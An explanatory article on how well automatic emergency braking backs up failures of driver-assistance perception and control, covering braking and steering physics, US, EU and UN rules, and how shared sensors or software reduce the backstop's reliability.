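# Automatic emergency braking as a backstop for perception failures: how well it prevents frontal and lateral collisions

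## What automatic emergency braking does and what it is asked to back up

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car when a collision ahead looks imminent and the driver has braked too little or not at all. Carmakers developed it mainly against rear-end crashes, and most current versions also brake for pedestrians. Honda began selling the first production car with automatic braking in 2003. Nearly every new car in the United States now has some form of AEB, and the European Union and Japan require it.

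AEB was originally designed to compensate for inattentive drivers. Many cars can now steer and control their own speed for long stretches, and when that automation misses an obstacle or gives a wrong command, AEB may be the last function that can prevent a crash. How much it helps then depends on what went wrong and whether the danger is ahead of the car or to its side.

### How an emergency stop unfolds

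Suppose a car is traveling at 80 km/h (50 mph) on a straight road toward a vehicle stopped in its lane, and the driver has not noticed it.

The car's sensors have to detect the stopped vehicle. Most AEB systems use radar and cameras. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023), a rule proposal from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the strengths and weaknesses of both. Automotive radar works from about 1 meter to more than 200 meters, and darkness, rain and fog affect it relatively little. It sends out a radio pulse of rising frequency and compares the echo with the original to measure an object's distance and relative speed. But radar is poor at identifying objects, and it has trouble with soft ones that reflect little of the signal, including people. A camera can tell a car from a pedestrian or a road sign. But a single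 camera has no depth perception, so it measures distance poorly, and darkness, heavy rain or a low sun degrades its images.

Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, locates and distinguishes objects very accurately, but it is expensive and bad weather can severely degrade it. NHTSA still considered it an emerging technology for AEB in 2023. Manufacturers use different sets of sensors. SAE Media's *Mobileye Ready to Meet FMVSS 127 with Vision-Only System* reports that the supplier Mobileye expects to meet the coming US standard with one front-facing camera, where other companies use at least two sensors. A system with only one camera has no other sensor to detect what the camera misses.

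Because a single reading is not enough to brake on, the software has to match the same object across successive readings and track how its position and speed change. It also combines and filters readings from different sensors, which is called sensor fusion. The sensors may register a parked car, a sign, a truck in the next lane and a stopped vehicle ahead at the same time, and the software has to pick out what lies in the car's path, since AEB should respond only to that. A wrong choice can cause false braking, or emergency braking without a real threat, which drivers often call phantom braking. NHTSA's proposal therefore included two tests in which the car must not brake hard, one where it drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches and one where it drives between two parked cars.

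For the chosen object the software estimates the time to collision (TTC). Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the test manual of the European program that rates new cars for safety, defines TTC as the time left before impact if both vehicles keep their present speeds:

TTC = distance to the object ÷ closing speed

At 80 km/h a car covers 22.2 meters a second, so a stopped vehicle is 5 seconds away at 111 meters and 2 seconds away at 44 meters. If the vehicle ahead were moving at 20 km/h, the same 111 meters would give 6.7 seconds. This calculation assumes constant speeds, so it overstates the time left whenever the vehicle ahead is braking.

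As the TTC shrinks, forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver with a sound and a light, and in some models with a vibrating seat or a brief pulse of the brakes. The driver may then steer around the obstacle or brake. If the driver brakes too gently, AEB adds the missing force, a function NHTSA calls dynamic brake support. If the driver does nothing, AEB brakes on its own, which NHTSA calls crash imminent braking.

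AEB works through the hardware of antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking, and electronic stability control, which can already brake individual wheels without the driver pressing the pedal. Some systems brake partially at first and apply full force only at the end. Audi's 2010 system braked at 3 m/s², then at 5 m/s², and applied full force roughly half a second before the predicted impact. In tests of cars from model years 2017 to 2019, NHTSA measured automatic braking of 0.31 to 1.27 g, where 1 g is 9.8 m/s². That range runs from a brisk everyday stop to about as hard as a road car can brake on dry asphalt.

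The car then either stops short of the vehicle or hits it at a lower speed. A slower impact does less harm to the people in both vehicles, but crash counts alone don't reflect this benefit.

### Related functions and Level 2 systems

Several other functions use the same sensors or brakes as AEB. NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide for car buyers, separates those that help momentarily from those that assist continuously.

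| Function | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking (AEB) | Brakes the car | When a collision ahead is imminent |
| Forward collision warning (FCW) | Alerts the driver, without slowing the car | When a collision ahead is likely |
| Adaptive cruise control (ACC) | Holds a set speed and a following distance | Continuously, once the driver switches it on |
| Lane departure warning | Alerts the driver | As the car nears or crosses a lane marking |
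| Lane keeping assistance | Steers, or brakes individual wheels, to bring the car back | When the car is about to drift out of its lane |
| Automated lane centering (ALC) | Steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane | Continuously, once the driver switches it on |

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) both brake for a vehicle ahead, and people easily confuse them. If ACC detected a stopped vehicle, it would begin slowing the car early and gently, and AEB would not need to activate. AEB is needed when ACC is off, has missed the vehicle, or cannot brake hard enough.

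A Level 2 system, on the industry's 0-to-5 automation scale, steers and controls speed together, typically by combining ACC with ALC. A human must supervise at all times, and according to NHTSA's guide, the driver remains responsible for driving and monitoring. So when a car under Level 2 control runs into a stopped vehicle, the automation, the supervising human and AEB have all failed to prevent the crash.

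### How many cars have it

On December 2, 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US auto insurers, announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a 2016 pledge to equip at least 95 percent of their cars, SUVs, pickups and vans with AEB. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of up to 8,500 pounds (about 3,900 kg) and 2026 for those of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg). These companies supply more than 99 percent of the US light-vehicle market.

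Automakers were slower to add AEB to heavier pickups and vans. When the companies reached the first milestone, 78 percent of Ford's vehicles in this class had AEB, compared with 47 percent of Stellantis's and 6 percent of General Motors', according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*. Stellantis was the last to equip the whole class, with AEB on every such vehicle it built between September 2025 and August 2026. The pledge set no separate target for these vehicles, so a company could keep it while leaving more than 5 percent of them without AEB.

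The pledge also requires little braking. A car qualifies if AEB cuts its speed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, which start at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. NHTSA objects in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that the vast majority of deaths, injuries and property damage crashes occur above 25 mph. Many current models do far better than the minimum, according to IIHS. A much stricter federal standard is due in 2029, though NHTSA has moved to delay it until 2031. For now, the performance of vehicles "equipped with AEB" varies widely. The term also describes only new vehicles, and older ones without AEB will stay on the road for years.

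### What AEB backs up

AEB is a backstop, a protective layer meant to act only after the layer that normally prevents the crash has failed. An upstream failure is the mistake in perception, planning or control, by a machine or a person, that occurs before AEB has to act. The US federal rule addresses mistakes by people. Its legal text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, gives its purpose as reducing deaths and injuries from crashes in which "drivers do not apply the brakes" or brake too weakly. Euro NCAP extends the idea to Level 2 systems. Its protocol for rating them, *Assisted Driving*, has a part called "Safety Backup", which covers collision avoidance, system failure and the state of the driver.

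Three quite different failures can send the same car into the same stopped vehicle.

Most published figures on the benefit of automatic emergency braking (AEB) in traffic come from cars with human drivers. A driver looking at a phone may miss a hazard, but the distraction does not impair the car's sensors and software, which AEB uses instead of the driver's eyes.

In a machine perception failure, a Level 2 system is in control and its software misses the stopped vehicle, places it in the next lane, or puts it at 150 meters when it is 80 meters away. ACC holds 80 km/h because its data show a clear road. Whether AEB can help depends on where it gets its data. Independent AEB uses sensor data that do not pass through the failed component, for example from a separate radar. Shared-input AEB uses the same sensor data or perception output as the function it is meant to back up, so it may miss the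 same vehicle for the same reason.

A machine control failure looks identical from the roadside. Here the Level 2 system detects the stopped vehicle and measures the distance correctly, then gives the wrong command anyway: it accelerates, or brakes far too late, or steers from an empty lane toward the obstacle. AEB now has good data even if it shares every sensor with the system that failed. Its difficulty comes afterward, because its braking has to prevail over a throttle or steering command that may still be in force. (People make control errors too. A driver can see the stopped vehicle perfectly well and press the accelerator instead of the brake.)

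AEB's success rate with distracted drivers is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would prevent a collision when the car's camera software has missed the obstacle. That rate is likely to be too high if AEB relies on the same software. An experiment that corrupts only the throttle command is similarly weak evidence about perception failures, because it doesn't affect AEB's ability to detect obstacles.

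AEB works as a backstop only if it detects the threat, it acts in time, its commands take effect, and braking is the right action.

Fog, glare or dirt on a sensor can cause perception to fail, and the US standard requires the car to detect such obstructions and alert the driver. An error by a working camera, such as mistaking a stopped truck for an overhead sign, is harder to deal with because there may be no malfunction to report.

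A detection can meet the perception condition but come too late to be useful. If the software recognizes the stopped vehicle at 20 meters, a car at 80 km/h has 0.9 seconds left before impact, and it travels more than 2 meters during each further tenth of a second of delay.

The commands take effect only if AEB is active, the brakes work, the tires grip, and no competing command cancels the braking. Official tests don't cover all of these conditions. The US procedure requires the accelerator to be released within half a second of the warning, unless cruise control is on, so a pass shows little about how AEB performs when something keeps commanding power.

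Stopping in the lane is the right action when a stationary vehicle is blocking it, but the wrong one when the threat is false and a truck is following closely. Stopping may also not help if the car is sliding toward the edge of the road.

### Frontal, lateral and crossing collisions

In a frontal collision, the car hits something ahead of it in its own path, such as the back of a stopped vehicle. The threat is longitudinal, so slowing down can prevent the collision. Euro NCAP's frontal tests include approaches to a stationary car, a car moving at a steady speed, and a moving car that then brakes. They also include an oncoming car that has drifted into the test car's lane.

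A lateral collision results from the car's own sideways movement, such as when it drifts into the next lane and sideswipes a van, or leaves the road and hits a tree. There may be nothing in front of the car for AEB to respond to until very late, and the functions that address these collisions mostly steer. Euro NCAP tests them under a separate protocol, *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* (2026), which defines emergency lane keeping as an automatic heading correction.

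In a crossing or turning conflict, another road user's path cuts across the car's path. For example, a car may go straight through a junction and hit the side of one coming from the left, or turn across the path of an oncoming car. Euro NCAP groups both with frontal collisions because the front of the tested car strikes the other vehicle. These conflicts are harder for AEB than a stopped vehicle ahead because the other car is in the path only briefly and may approach from outside the sensors' field of view. NHTSA noted in 2023 that pedestrian AEB also operated mainly when the car was moving in a straight line.

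The label also depends on which car it is applied to. When a car drifts over the center line toward oncoming traffic, the threat is lateral for the drifting car and longitudinal for the car it is about to hit. At a junction, one driver's frontal collision is the other's side impact, so a statistic on side collisions means little unless we know which of the two vehicles had AEB.

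## The physics: why braking stops forward collisions better than sideways ones

Hard braking reduces a car's speed at a roughly constant rate and leaves its direction almost unchanged. If it starts early enough, it keeps the car from hitting a stopped vehicle straight ahead, but it usually isn't enough to prevent a collision when the car is curving out of its lane.

### How early the brakes must act

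A car traveling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a comes to rest after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v/2 × v/a:

stopping distance = v² ÷ (2a)

To avoid a stationary object, AEB has to start braking at least that far away. Dividing the distance by v gives the TTC at that point:

latest TTC for braking = v ÷ (2a)

A good car on dry asphalt can slow at about 9 m/s², the value that *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) used for emergency braking in its simulations of crashes with cyclists and pedestrians. At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), the car then stops in 3.9 meters, so AEB can start braking as late as a time to collision (TTC) of 0.46 seconds. At 80 km/h, the car stops in 27.4 meters, and braking must start by a TTC of 1.23 seconds. Doubling the speed doubles the TTC at which braking must start and quadruples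 the stopping distance.

If the vehicle ahead is moving at a constant speed, v is the closing speed, because the car behind only has to slow to match it. A car doing 80 km/h behind one doing 20 km/h needs a gap of 15.4 meters, or a TTC of 0.93 seconds.

These are ideal figures, since real brakes take a moment to build up force. *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, a simulation study by Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues from the Spanish testing company Applus IDIADA, assumed a delay of 0.065 seconds followed by a steady rise in deceleration to 10 m/s² over 0.4 seconds. From 60 km/h, the simple formula with 10 m/s² gives a stopping distance of 13.9 meters, while this more realistic profile gives 18.2 meters. The difference equals about a quarter of a second of travel at the initial speed. This quarter second adds more than half to the latest TTC at which braking can still prevent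 a collision at 30 km/h, but less than a fifth at 120 km/h.

Sensing and processing take time before braking begins. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites estimates that an automated system at 120 km/h takes 0.17 seconds to sense that it must brake, while a human driver needs about 0.7 seconds to sense the danger and respond. At that speed, the car travels almost 6 meters in 0.17 seconds and about 23 meters in 0.7 seconds. The review also describes a 2019 study by Haus, Sherony and Gabler that applied theoretical AEB systems to US pedestrian crash data. The systems avoided more crashes when they had less delay and when they started braking at a higher time to collision (TTC), whether they braked early and gently or late and hard.

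### Steering around the same obstacle

A driver can also go around a stopped vehicle. If the car accelerates sideways at a constant rate a_lat, it moves y = ½ × a_lat × t² in time t. Solving for the time gives:

latest TTC for steering ≈ √(2y ÷ a_lat)

This formula does not include forward speed. To clear a car directly in its path, the approaching car has to move about 2 meters sideways. A hard swerve on a dry road accelerates it sideways at 5 m/s², so the swerve takes √(4 ÷ 5), or 0.89 seconds, at both 30 km/h and 120 km/h.

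At 30 km/h, braking can start as late as 0.46 seconds before the projected impact and still prevent it, well after it is too late to steer clear. The latest times for braking and steering are equal when v = 2a × √(2y ÷ a_lat), which comes to 16.1 m/s, or 58 km/h. Above that speed, a driver can still steer clear when it is too late to stop.

In simulations by Esquer and colleagues, the crossover was nearly the same. At 60 km/h, with a stationary car fully in the way, a car could avoid a collision by steering as late as 16.8 meters from the obstacle, but it had to brake by 18.2 meters. When the two cars overlapped by only half their width, steering could start later than braking from 50 km/h upward, because the car had less distance to move sideways.

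However, the steering formula makes swerving look easier than it is, because it leaves out straightening the car afterward. After 0.89 seconds the car has just cleared the obstacle, but it is also moving sideways at 4.5 m/s, and straightening up at the same 5 m/s² would take another 2 meters of road width. If the car must be traveling straight again within the original 2 meters, the maneuver takes 1.26 seconds and the crossover rises to 82 km/h. Esquer and colleagues simulated a complete lane change and still found a crossover near 60 km/h because they allowed sideways acceleration of up to 10 m/s². They describe this steering as feasible for skilled drivers, but most people who have just looked up from a phone could not do it.

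Braking also reduces the speed of impact when it starts too late to prevent a collision, whereas a car that swerves too late may hit the obstacle at nearly full speed.

### Late braking and wet roads

If braking starts at distance d from a stationary object, and d is too short, the speed at impact is:

impact speed = √(v² − 2ad)

A braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its stopping distance. Halfway through that distance, it still has 71 percent of its initial speed, so braking even slightly late can leave it moving fast at impact. At 80 km/h, braking 0.2 seconds late leaves the car 4.4 meters short of the distance it needs, and it hits the obstacle at 32 km/h.

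AEB designers have a reason to delay hard braking. A driver closing on a slow or stopped vehicle often intends to steer around it, and braking hard before then would be false braking. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) gives a method for calculating how long a driver can still avoid the collision comfortably. It checks whether the driver could brake to the speed of the vehicle ahead with some room to spare and, if not, whether the driver could still steer past it. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* included two algorithms that delayed full braking until the car could no longer steer clear of the cyclist, and one of them also waited until the cyclist could no longer get out of the way. All the algorithms in that study started with gentler braking of 4 m/s². The drafters of the UN rule on AEB in cars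 also had papers on the last point to brake and the last point to steer in May 2018, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' database entry *UN Regulation No. 152*.

Below 58 km/h this waiting costs nothing in the ideal case, because the brakes can still prevent the crash after steering no longer can. At higher speeds the cost rises steeply:

| Initial speed | Stopping distance | Latest TTC for braking | Latest TTC for steering | Impact speed if braking waits until steering is too late |
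|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 3.9 m | 0.46 s | 0.89 s | No impact |
| 50 km/h | 10.7 m | 0.77 s | 0.89 s | No impact |
| 80 km/h | 27.4 m | 1.23 s | 0.89 s | 42 km/h |
| 120 km/h | 61.7 m | 1.85 s | 0.89 s | 86 km/h |

The table assumes a dry road. If rain cuts the available braking to 5 m/s², a stop from 80 km/h takes 49 meters instead of 27, and AEB has to start braking 2.2 seconds before impact instead of 1.23. If the software still starts braking at the dry-road limit, the car hits the obstacle at 53 km/h.

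Wet roads affect steering less than braking, because the time needed to swerve is inversely proportional to the square root of the grip. If sideways grip falls in the same proportion as braking grip, the swerve takes 1.2 seconds instead of 0.89, and the speed above which swerving needs less distance than braking drops to 43 km/h.

### A car steered out of its lane

Now suppose the road ahead is empty but the car steers wrongly. A Level 2 system is driving at 22.4 m/s (50 mph) on a straight road when it turns the wheels slightly and holds them there, so the car follows a curve with a radius R of 200 meters. The car is 1.8 meters wide and started in the middle of a 3.6-meter lane, which leaves 0.9 meters on each side.

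After traveling a distance s along the curve, the car has turned by an angle of s/R. Its average angle over that distance is half as large, so it has moved sideways by roughly:

sideways movement ≈ s² ÷ (2R)

Setting this equal to 0.9 meters gives s = √(2 × 200 × 0.9), or 19 meters. The car reaches the line in 0.85 seconds.

To stop within 19 meters, the car would have to slow at v² ÷ (2s), which is 13.2 m/s² or about 1.35 g, more than ordinary tires can provide. Even the 10 m/s² that Esquer and colleagues assumed for full braking would not be enough. At a more typical 9 m/s², the car crosses the line at 46 km/h and stops after 28 meters, about a meter into the next lane.

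Real braking would also be less effective than in this calculation, which applies full force the instant the steering goes wrong. If detection and brake build-up together take 0.3 seconds, the car has 12 meters left and would need to slow at more than 20 m/s².

With the wheels held at the same angle, a slow car and a fast one leave the lane at almost the same spot. Braking shortens the distance the car travels along the wrong path, but the path still leads out of the lane.

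A steering correction needs much less force. If a correcting function steers the car back at 5 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the error, the car moves at most 0.3 meters sideways and never reaches the line. The correction could start as late as 0.69 seconds after the error and still work. These figures ignore steering lag, but they show that steering at 5 m/s² keeps the car in its lane when braking at 9 m/s² does not.

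A tire has a limited amount of grip to divide between braking and steering. If the tires can supply 9 m/s² in total and braking uses 8, only about 4 is left for steering. Full braking can therefore weaken the steering correction that would bring the car back.

### Why AEB may get no signal at all

A lane departure may not change the TTC that AEB relies on. Suppose the car in the example is following a truck 45 meters ahead, with both at 22.4 m/s. The gap is not closing, so the TTC is infinite, and it stays infinite as the car curves toward the line. As the car turns, the truck moves out of the car's projected path, and the software may stop treating the truck as a threat. Without a vehicle ahead, AEB has no TTC to calculate.

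A tree or an oncoming car may eventually be in the car's path, but usually only after the car has left its lane. To act sooner, a system has to measure the distance to the lane marking and the speed at which the car is approaching it. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the time to line crossing, the sideways equivalent of TTC. Like TTC, this estimate is less accurate when speeds are changing. Half a second after the steering error, the car in the example is 0.59 meters from the line and moving sideways at 1.25 m/s, which gives an estimate of 0.47 seconds. It actually reaches the line in 0.35 seconds because its sideways speed is still rising.

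The calculation also depends on the software locating the lane correctly. If the software misplaces the lane marking, a function that uses the same data may calculate that the car is in the middle of the lane.

### Small overlaps, crossing traffic and limited views

Some threats ahead share part of this problem, because a collision depends on sideways movement that is difficult to predict.

A collision is harder to predict when only the corner of the car would hit the object. A one-degree error in the car's estimated heading moves its predicted position 40 meters ahead by 0.7 meters to the side. The car would still hit a stopped vehicle that fills the lane, but if the predicted overlap is only 20 centimeters, the error can turn a predicted hit into a miss or the reverse.

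Pedestrians add uncertainty because they can stop or turn back. Esquer and colleagues reasoned that a person on foot needs about 1 meter to stop, so their simulations let the car intervene only once the pedestrian was within 1 meter of its path. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h who would be hit three quarters of the way across the car's front is then 1.7 seconds from the point of impact, and simulated braking could prevent the collision even with the car traveling at 100 km/h. If the point of impact is only a tenth of the way across, 0.85 seconds remain, and braking failed at a car speed of 50 km/h. When the pedestrian ran at 8 km/h toward the middle of the car, braking worked at car speeds up to 40 km/h, but steering didn't work at any speed.

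Collisions between crossing cars are harder still to prevent. Suppose two cars approach a junction at right angles, both at 50 km/h and both 1.5 seconds, or 21 meters, from the point where their paths cross. The other driver can still stop by braking at 4.6 m/s², which is firm but well within what any car can do. If AEB brakes then, it may be reacting to someone who is about to stop at the line. If it waits for certainty, it soon runs out of time, because at 50 km/h full braking has to begin at least 0.77 seconds before impact.

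The angle between two cars' paths also affects what their sensors can detect. When two cars are on a collision course at constant speeds, each stays at the same angle as seen from the other. If their paths cross at right angles and their speeds are equal, that angle is 45 degrees from straight ahead. If one is moving at 20 km/h and the other at 50 km/h, the faster car is 68 degrees to the side of the slower one. A sensor on the slower car that covers 50 degrees on either side would not detect the faster car until just before the impact, however long its range.

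Parked cars and buildings can hide a threat just as well. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a US carmakers' group, submitted to NHTSA a simulation of one of the tests in the new federal standard, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. In the simulation, the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid contact.

Braking earlier would compensate for short warning times, but it would rely on less certain predictions. Patrick Seiniger of Germany's federal road research institute notes in *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles* (2021) that AEB typically brakes one to two seconds before the calculated crash, and that drivers can always overrule it because the calculation may be wrong. In the ideal case, braking one second before the calculated crash is enough to stop in time from 65 km/h, and braking two seconds before is enough from 130 km/h.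 At higher speeds, AEB therefore needs to brake earlier, while the other road user can still change course.

Carmakers raised this objection when they asked NHTSA to relax its standard. Toyota argued that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen argued that pedestrians may change path, making an early stop unnecessary, and that the car behind might hit the braking car. NHTSA rejected the requests in November 2024, calling the arguments largely speculative because the companies had no data showing that false braking would increase. But NHTSA had no such data either, and assumed in its cost-benefit analysis that false braking would stay as common as it is today. It estimated the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs, so a moderate increase in false braking would be unlikely to change the result.

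The objection is physically sound, but it is still unclear how often it matters on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Terms of reference for a new AEBS informal working group*, a UN working group will consider raising the speeds at which AEB must avoid a crash and adding collision points. It will also consider whether cars can avoid false activation.

### When braking does help against a sideways threat

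In the lane-departure example, immediate full braking would stop the car before it reached the line if it were initially traveling below about 66 km/h. With a 0.3-second delay, the limit falls to about 57 km/h. Braking alone can therefore sometimes keep a wrongly steered car in its lane on city streets.

A more gradual lane departure also leaves more room to brake. A car moving at 22.4 m/s and drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s takes 1.8 seconds to drift 0.9 meters, while traveling 40 meters forward. Full braking would stop it in 28 meters, after a drift of about 0.6 meters. That would prevent the departure but leave the car stationary in a live traffic lane, when a slight turn of the wheel would have been enough.

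When the car cannot stop in time, braking still makes the impact less severe. In the original example, the car crosses the line at 46 km/h instead of 81 km/h, with about a third of the kinetic energy. This matters a great deal if there is a tree beyond the line, but less against an oncoming car, whose own speed adds to the impact. *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023) considers a vehicle that crosses the center line toward the equipped car and concludes that emergency braking cannot avoid the collision, because the stopped car would still be in the other vehicle's path. Its proposed system warns the driver at a TTC of about 3.3 seconds and steers at 2 seconds. If there is no free path, it brakes as hard as it can to reduce the damage.

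Brakes can also turn a car toward one side by slowing the wheels on that side more than those on the other, and some lane-keeping systems use this instead of the steering. *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022) describes tests of evasive maneuvers at 65 km/h with steering alone, braking alone, and both. The car, which had separately controlled brakes on each wheel, moved sideways significantly sooner with braking alone than with steering alone, mainly because the steering system was slower to respond.

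These benefits depend on something triggering the brakes, and a car drifting toward an empty lane or a grass verge may not trigger ordinary AEB.

### What a steering intervention needs

A car that brakes in its lane stays in space it was about to occupy anyway, and the main new danger comes from behind, whereas swerving takes it into space that something else may be using. Before steering automatically, the car therefore has to confirm that this space is free, including the parts that AEB's forward sensors do not cover. A vehicle approaching from behind in the next lane at 30 km/h faster than the car closes a 25-meter gap in three seconds, so a sensor that covers only the area right beside the car could miss it.

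A swerve also has to end somewhere safe. Braking leaves the car slower or stationary, but a swerving car is still moving sideways at speed and has to straighten up before it reaches traffic in the next lane or the edge of the road. The problem is greater if the driver cannot take over afterward. *UN R79* (2019), a since-superseded proposal by CLEPA and OICA, the trade associations of parts suppliers and carmakers, concerned drivers who had fallen ill at the wheel. The car would change lanes by itself to reach a "target stop area", such as the hard shoulder, where a collision was unlikely.

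Some designs leave the decision to swerve to the driver. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* distinguishes autonomous emergency steering, in which the car steers by itself, from emergency steering support, which strengthens or adjusts a maneuver the driver has begun. Esquer and colleagues had emergency steering support in mind, which does little for a driver who hasn't noticed the danger.

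### Legal limits on emergency steering

Regulators have tightly restricted automatic steering. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which many countries outside the United States apply, defines an emergency steering function as one that detects a potential collision and steers for a limited time to avoid it or reduce its severity. The function can respond to an obstacle in the car's path, or to a vehicle in the next lane when either vehicle drifts toward the other. Manufacturers may choose which of these situations to cover.

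The function must monitor its surroundings continuously and may act only when it detects a risk of collision. It must not steer the car off the road or into another road user. It must not take the car across a lane marking, but if the car is already drifting or changing lanes, it may steer it back into its original lane. If one side of the lane has no marking, it may move the car at most 0.75 meters toward that side. The driver must be able to override it with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the force needed to lift 5 kilograms.

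These limits rule out the swerve from the earlier calculation. A car 1.8 meters wide in the middle of a 3.5-meter lane has 0.85 meters on each side. With the vehicle widths and small margin that Esquer and colleagues assumed, it has to move about 1.9 meters sideways to pass a stationary car squarely ahead. An emergency steering function that stays within these limits can help with a pedestrian at the edge of the lane or a vehicle that sticks out into it. It cannot go around a car that blocks the lane, so at highway speeds mostly only human drivers can use the extra time that steering allows.

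The UN has since amended the regulation. The latest series of changes, adopted in March 2026, is meant to allow approval of automated vehicles, including those without manual controls, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 79*.

### Legal limits on emergency lane keeping

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) sets minimum standards for the emergency lane-keeping systems that EU law requires in passenger cars and vans. These systems combine a lane departure warning with automatic correction by steering or by braking individual wheels. The United Nations (2025) circulated the same rules as a draft Regulation No. 178, which entered into force on January 11, 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

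The correction has to work between 70 and 130 km/h on straight, flat, dry roads with solid lane markings in good condition. It may let a tire go up to 0.3 meters past the line. At dashed lines the system only has to warn, because drivers may legally cross them and current technology has difficulty detecting whether a driver means to. The Commission was concerned that unwanted corrections would lead people to switch the system off. The system does not have to operate where there are no markings. Euro NCAP's definition of emergency lane keeping also covers the road edge and oncoming or overtaking traffic in the next lane.

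The EU rule requires the car to correct only slow drifts, with sideways speeds of 0.2 to 0.5 m/s, or up to 0.3 m/s when the car is traveling faster than 100 km/h. In the official test, the car leaves its straight path at 72 km/h on a curve with a radius of at least 1,200 meters, then drifts with no force on the steering wheel, as it might if the driver had dozed off. The wrongly steered car in the example follows a curve six times as tight and reaches the line at a sideways speed of 2.1 m/s, more than four times the highest the rule covers. A system may do better than the minimum, but type approval doesn't guarantee that it will.

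The driver can override the correction with the same 50-newton force as for emergency steering. Manufacturers may also let the system suppress itself while AEB or electronic stability control is intervening, which avoids conflicting demands on the tires, or while another automated steering function, such as lane centering, controls the car's sideways movement. A carmaker can therefore comply with the EU rule even if emergency lane keeping is inactive when the lane-centering system steers the car out of its lane.

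## The reliability argument: when the backstop fails together with what it backs up

Even with enough road left to stop, AEB prevents a collision only if it detects the obstacle that the driver or the automation has missed. The benefit of this second layer depends on a conditional probability:

crash rate = rate of upstream failures × probability that AEB fails, given an upstream failure

The second factor covers only the obstacles that the first layer missed. AEB may do much worse on those than on obstacles in general.

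### A worked example

Suppose a Level 2 system's perception software misses an obstacle in the car's path once per million kilometers, and AEB misses 1 obstacle in 10 when engineers test it alone. If the two failures are independent, AEB also misses 1 in 10 of the obstacles that the Level 2 system missed, and the car crashes once per 10 million kilometers.

Now suppose that in 40 percent of upstream misses, the same cause also blinds AEB. In the other 60 percent, AEB still misses 1 in 10. The conditional probability of failure becomes:

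0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46

The car now crashes once per 2.2 million km. AEB scores the same in tests as before, but prevents 54 percent of the crashes instead of 90 percent.

| AEB's miss rate when tested alone | Upstream misses that also blind AEB | Probability that AEB fails, given an upstream miss | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | None | 0.10 | 10 million km |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 0.19 | 5.3 million km |
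| 1 in 10 | 40% | 0.46 | 2.2 million km |
| 1 in 100 | 40% | 0.41 | 2.5 million km |
| 1 in 100 | None | 0.01 | 100 million km |

With a 40 percent overlap between perception failures and AEB failures, making AEB ten times as reliable in tests would barely change the crash rate. Cutting the overlap to 10 percent would more than double the distance between crashes.

The formula applies to lane departures too. If a Level 2 system misplaces the lane marking and drifts toward a grass verge, ordinary AEB usually has nothing to brake for, so its probability of failure is close to 1 even if it shares no parts with the lane-centering software.

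The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every obstacle that both layers miss as a crash. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which relates perception errors to failures of the whole vehicle, includes the traffic situation because some errors never lead to a collision. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the example of a sensor that identifies an object in 59 frames out of 60, and argues that an error with no effect on safety should not count as a failure. A miss that lasts until the crash is more likely to have a persistent cause, such as darkness or an oddly shaped vehicle, and that cause may well affect AEB too.

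The overlap also matters less if perception hardly ever fails. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) simulated automated vehicles whose driving decisions fail at least as often after a perception failure as after a correct detection. Because perception failures were rare, safety still depended mainly on how often those decisions, including the safety monitors, failed after a correct detection. At the low end of the paper's range, they fail for one in a million correctly detected hazards. If they failed for missed hazards with a probability of 0.46, missed hazards would cause as many crashes as bad decisions after correct detections once perception missed 2.2 hazards in a million.

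### Why both layers miss the same obstacle

The simplest cause is a camera shared by the Level 2 system and AEB, because dirt on the windshield then degrades both. The US standard requires a warning light in that case, but it also lets the car reduce AEB's performance or switch it off, as NHTSA confirmed in its 2024 reply to the carmakers. Toyota had argued that AEB working from a misaligned sensor might brake for no reason. A fault that impairs the Level 2 system can therefore legally leave the car without AEB, so that the only remaining backstop is the driver, who has to notice the warning light.

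ACC and AEB can also fail together when the camera is clean, because both may depend on the same perception model. If that neural network fails to recognize an overturned truck, the truck is missing from the list of objects that both functions receive, so writing the braking software separately would not help.

Sensor fusion can spread an error from one sensor to the whole system. Suppose the radar detects a stopped truck, but the camera software classifies it as an overhead sign. If the fusion software prioritizes the camera, it discards the radar reading, and an AEB function that uses the fused data also misses the truck. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of security research on automated vehicles' perception, describes fusion logic as a new dependency that can turn redundancy into a point of failure.

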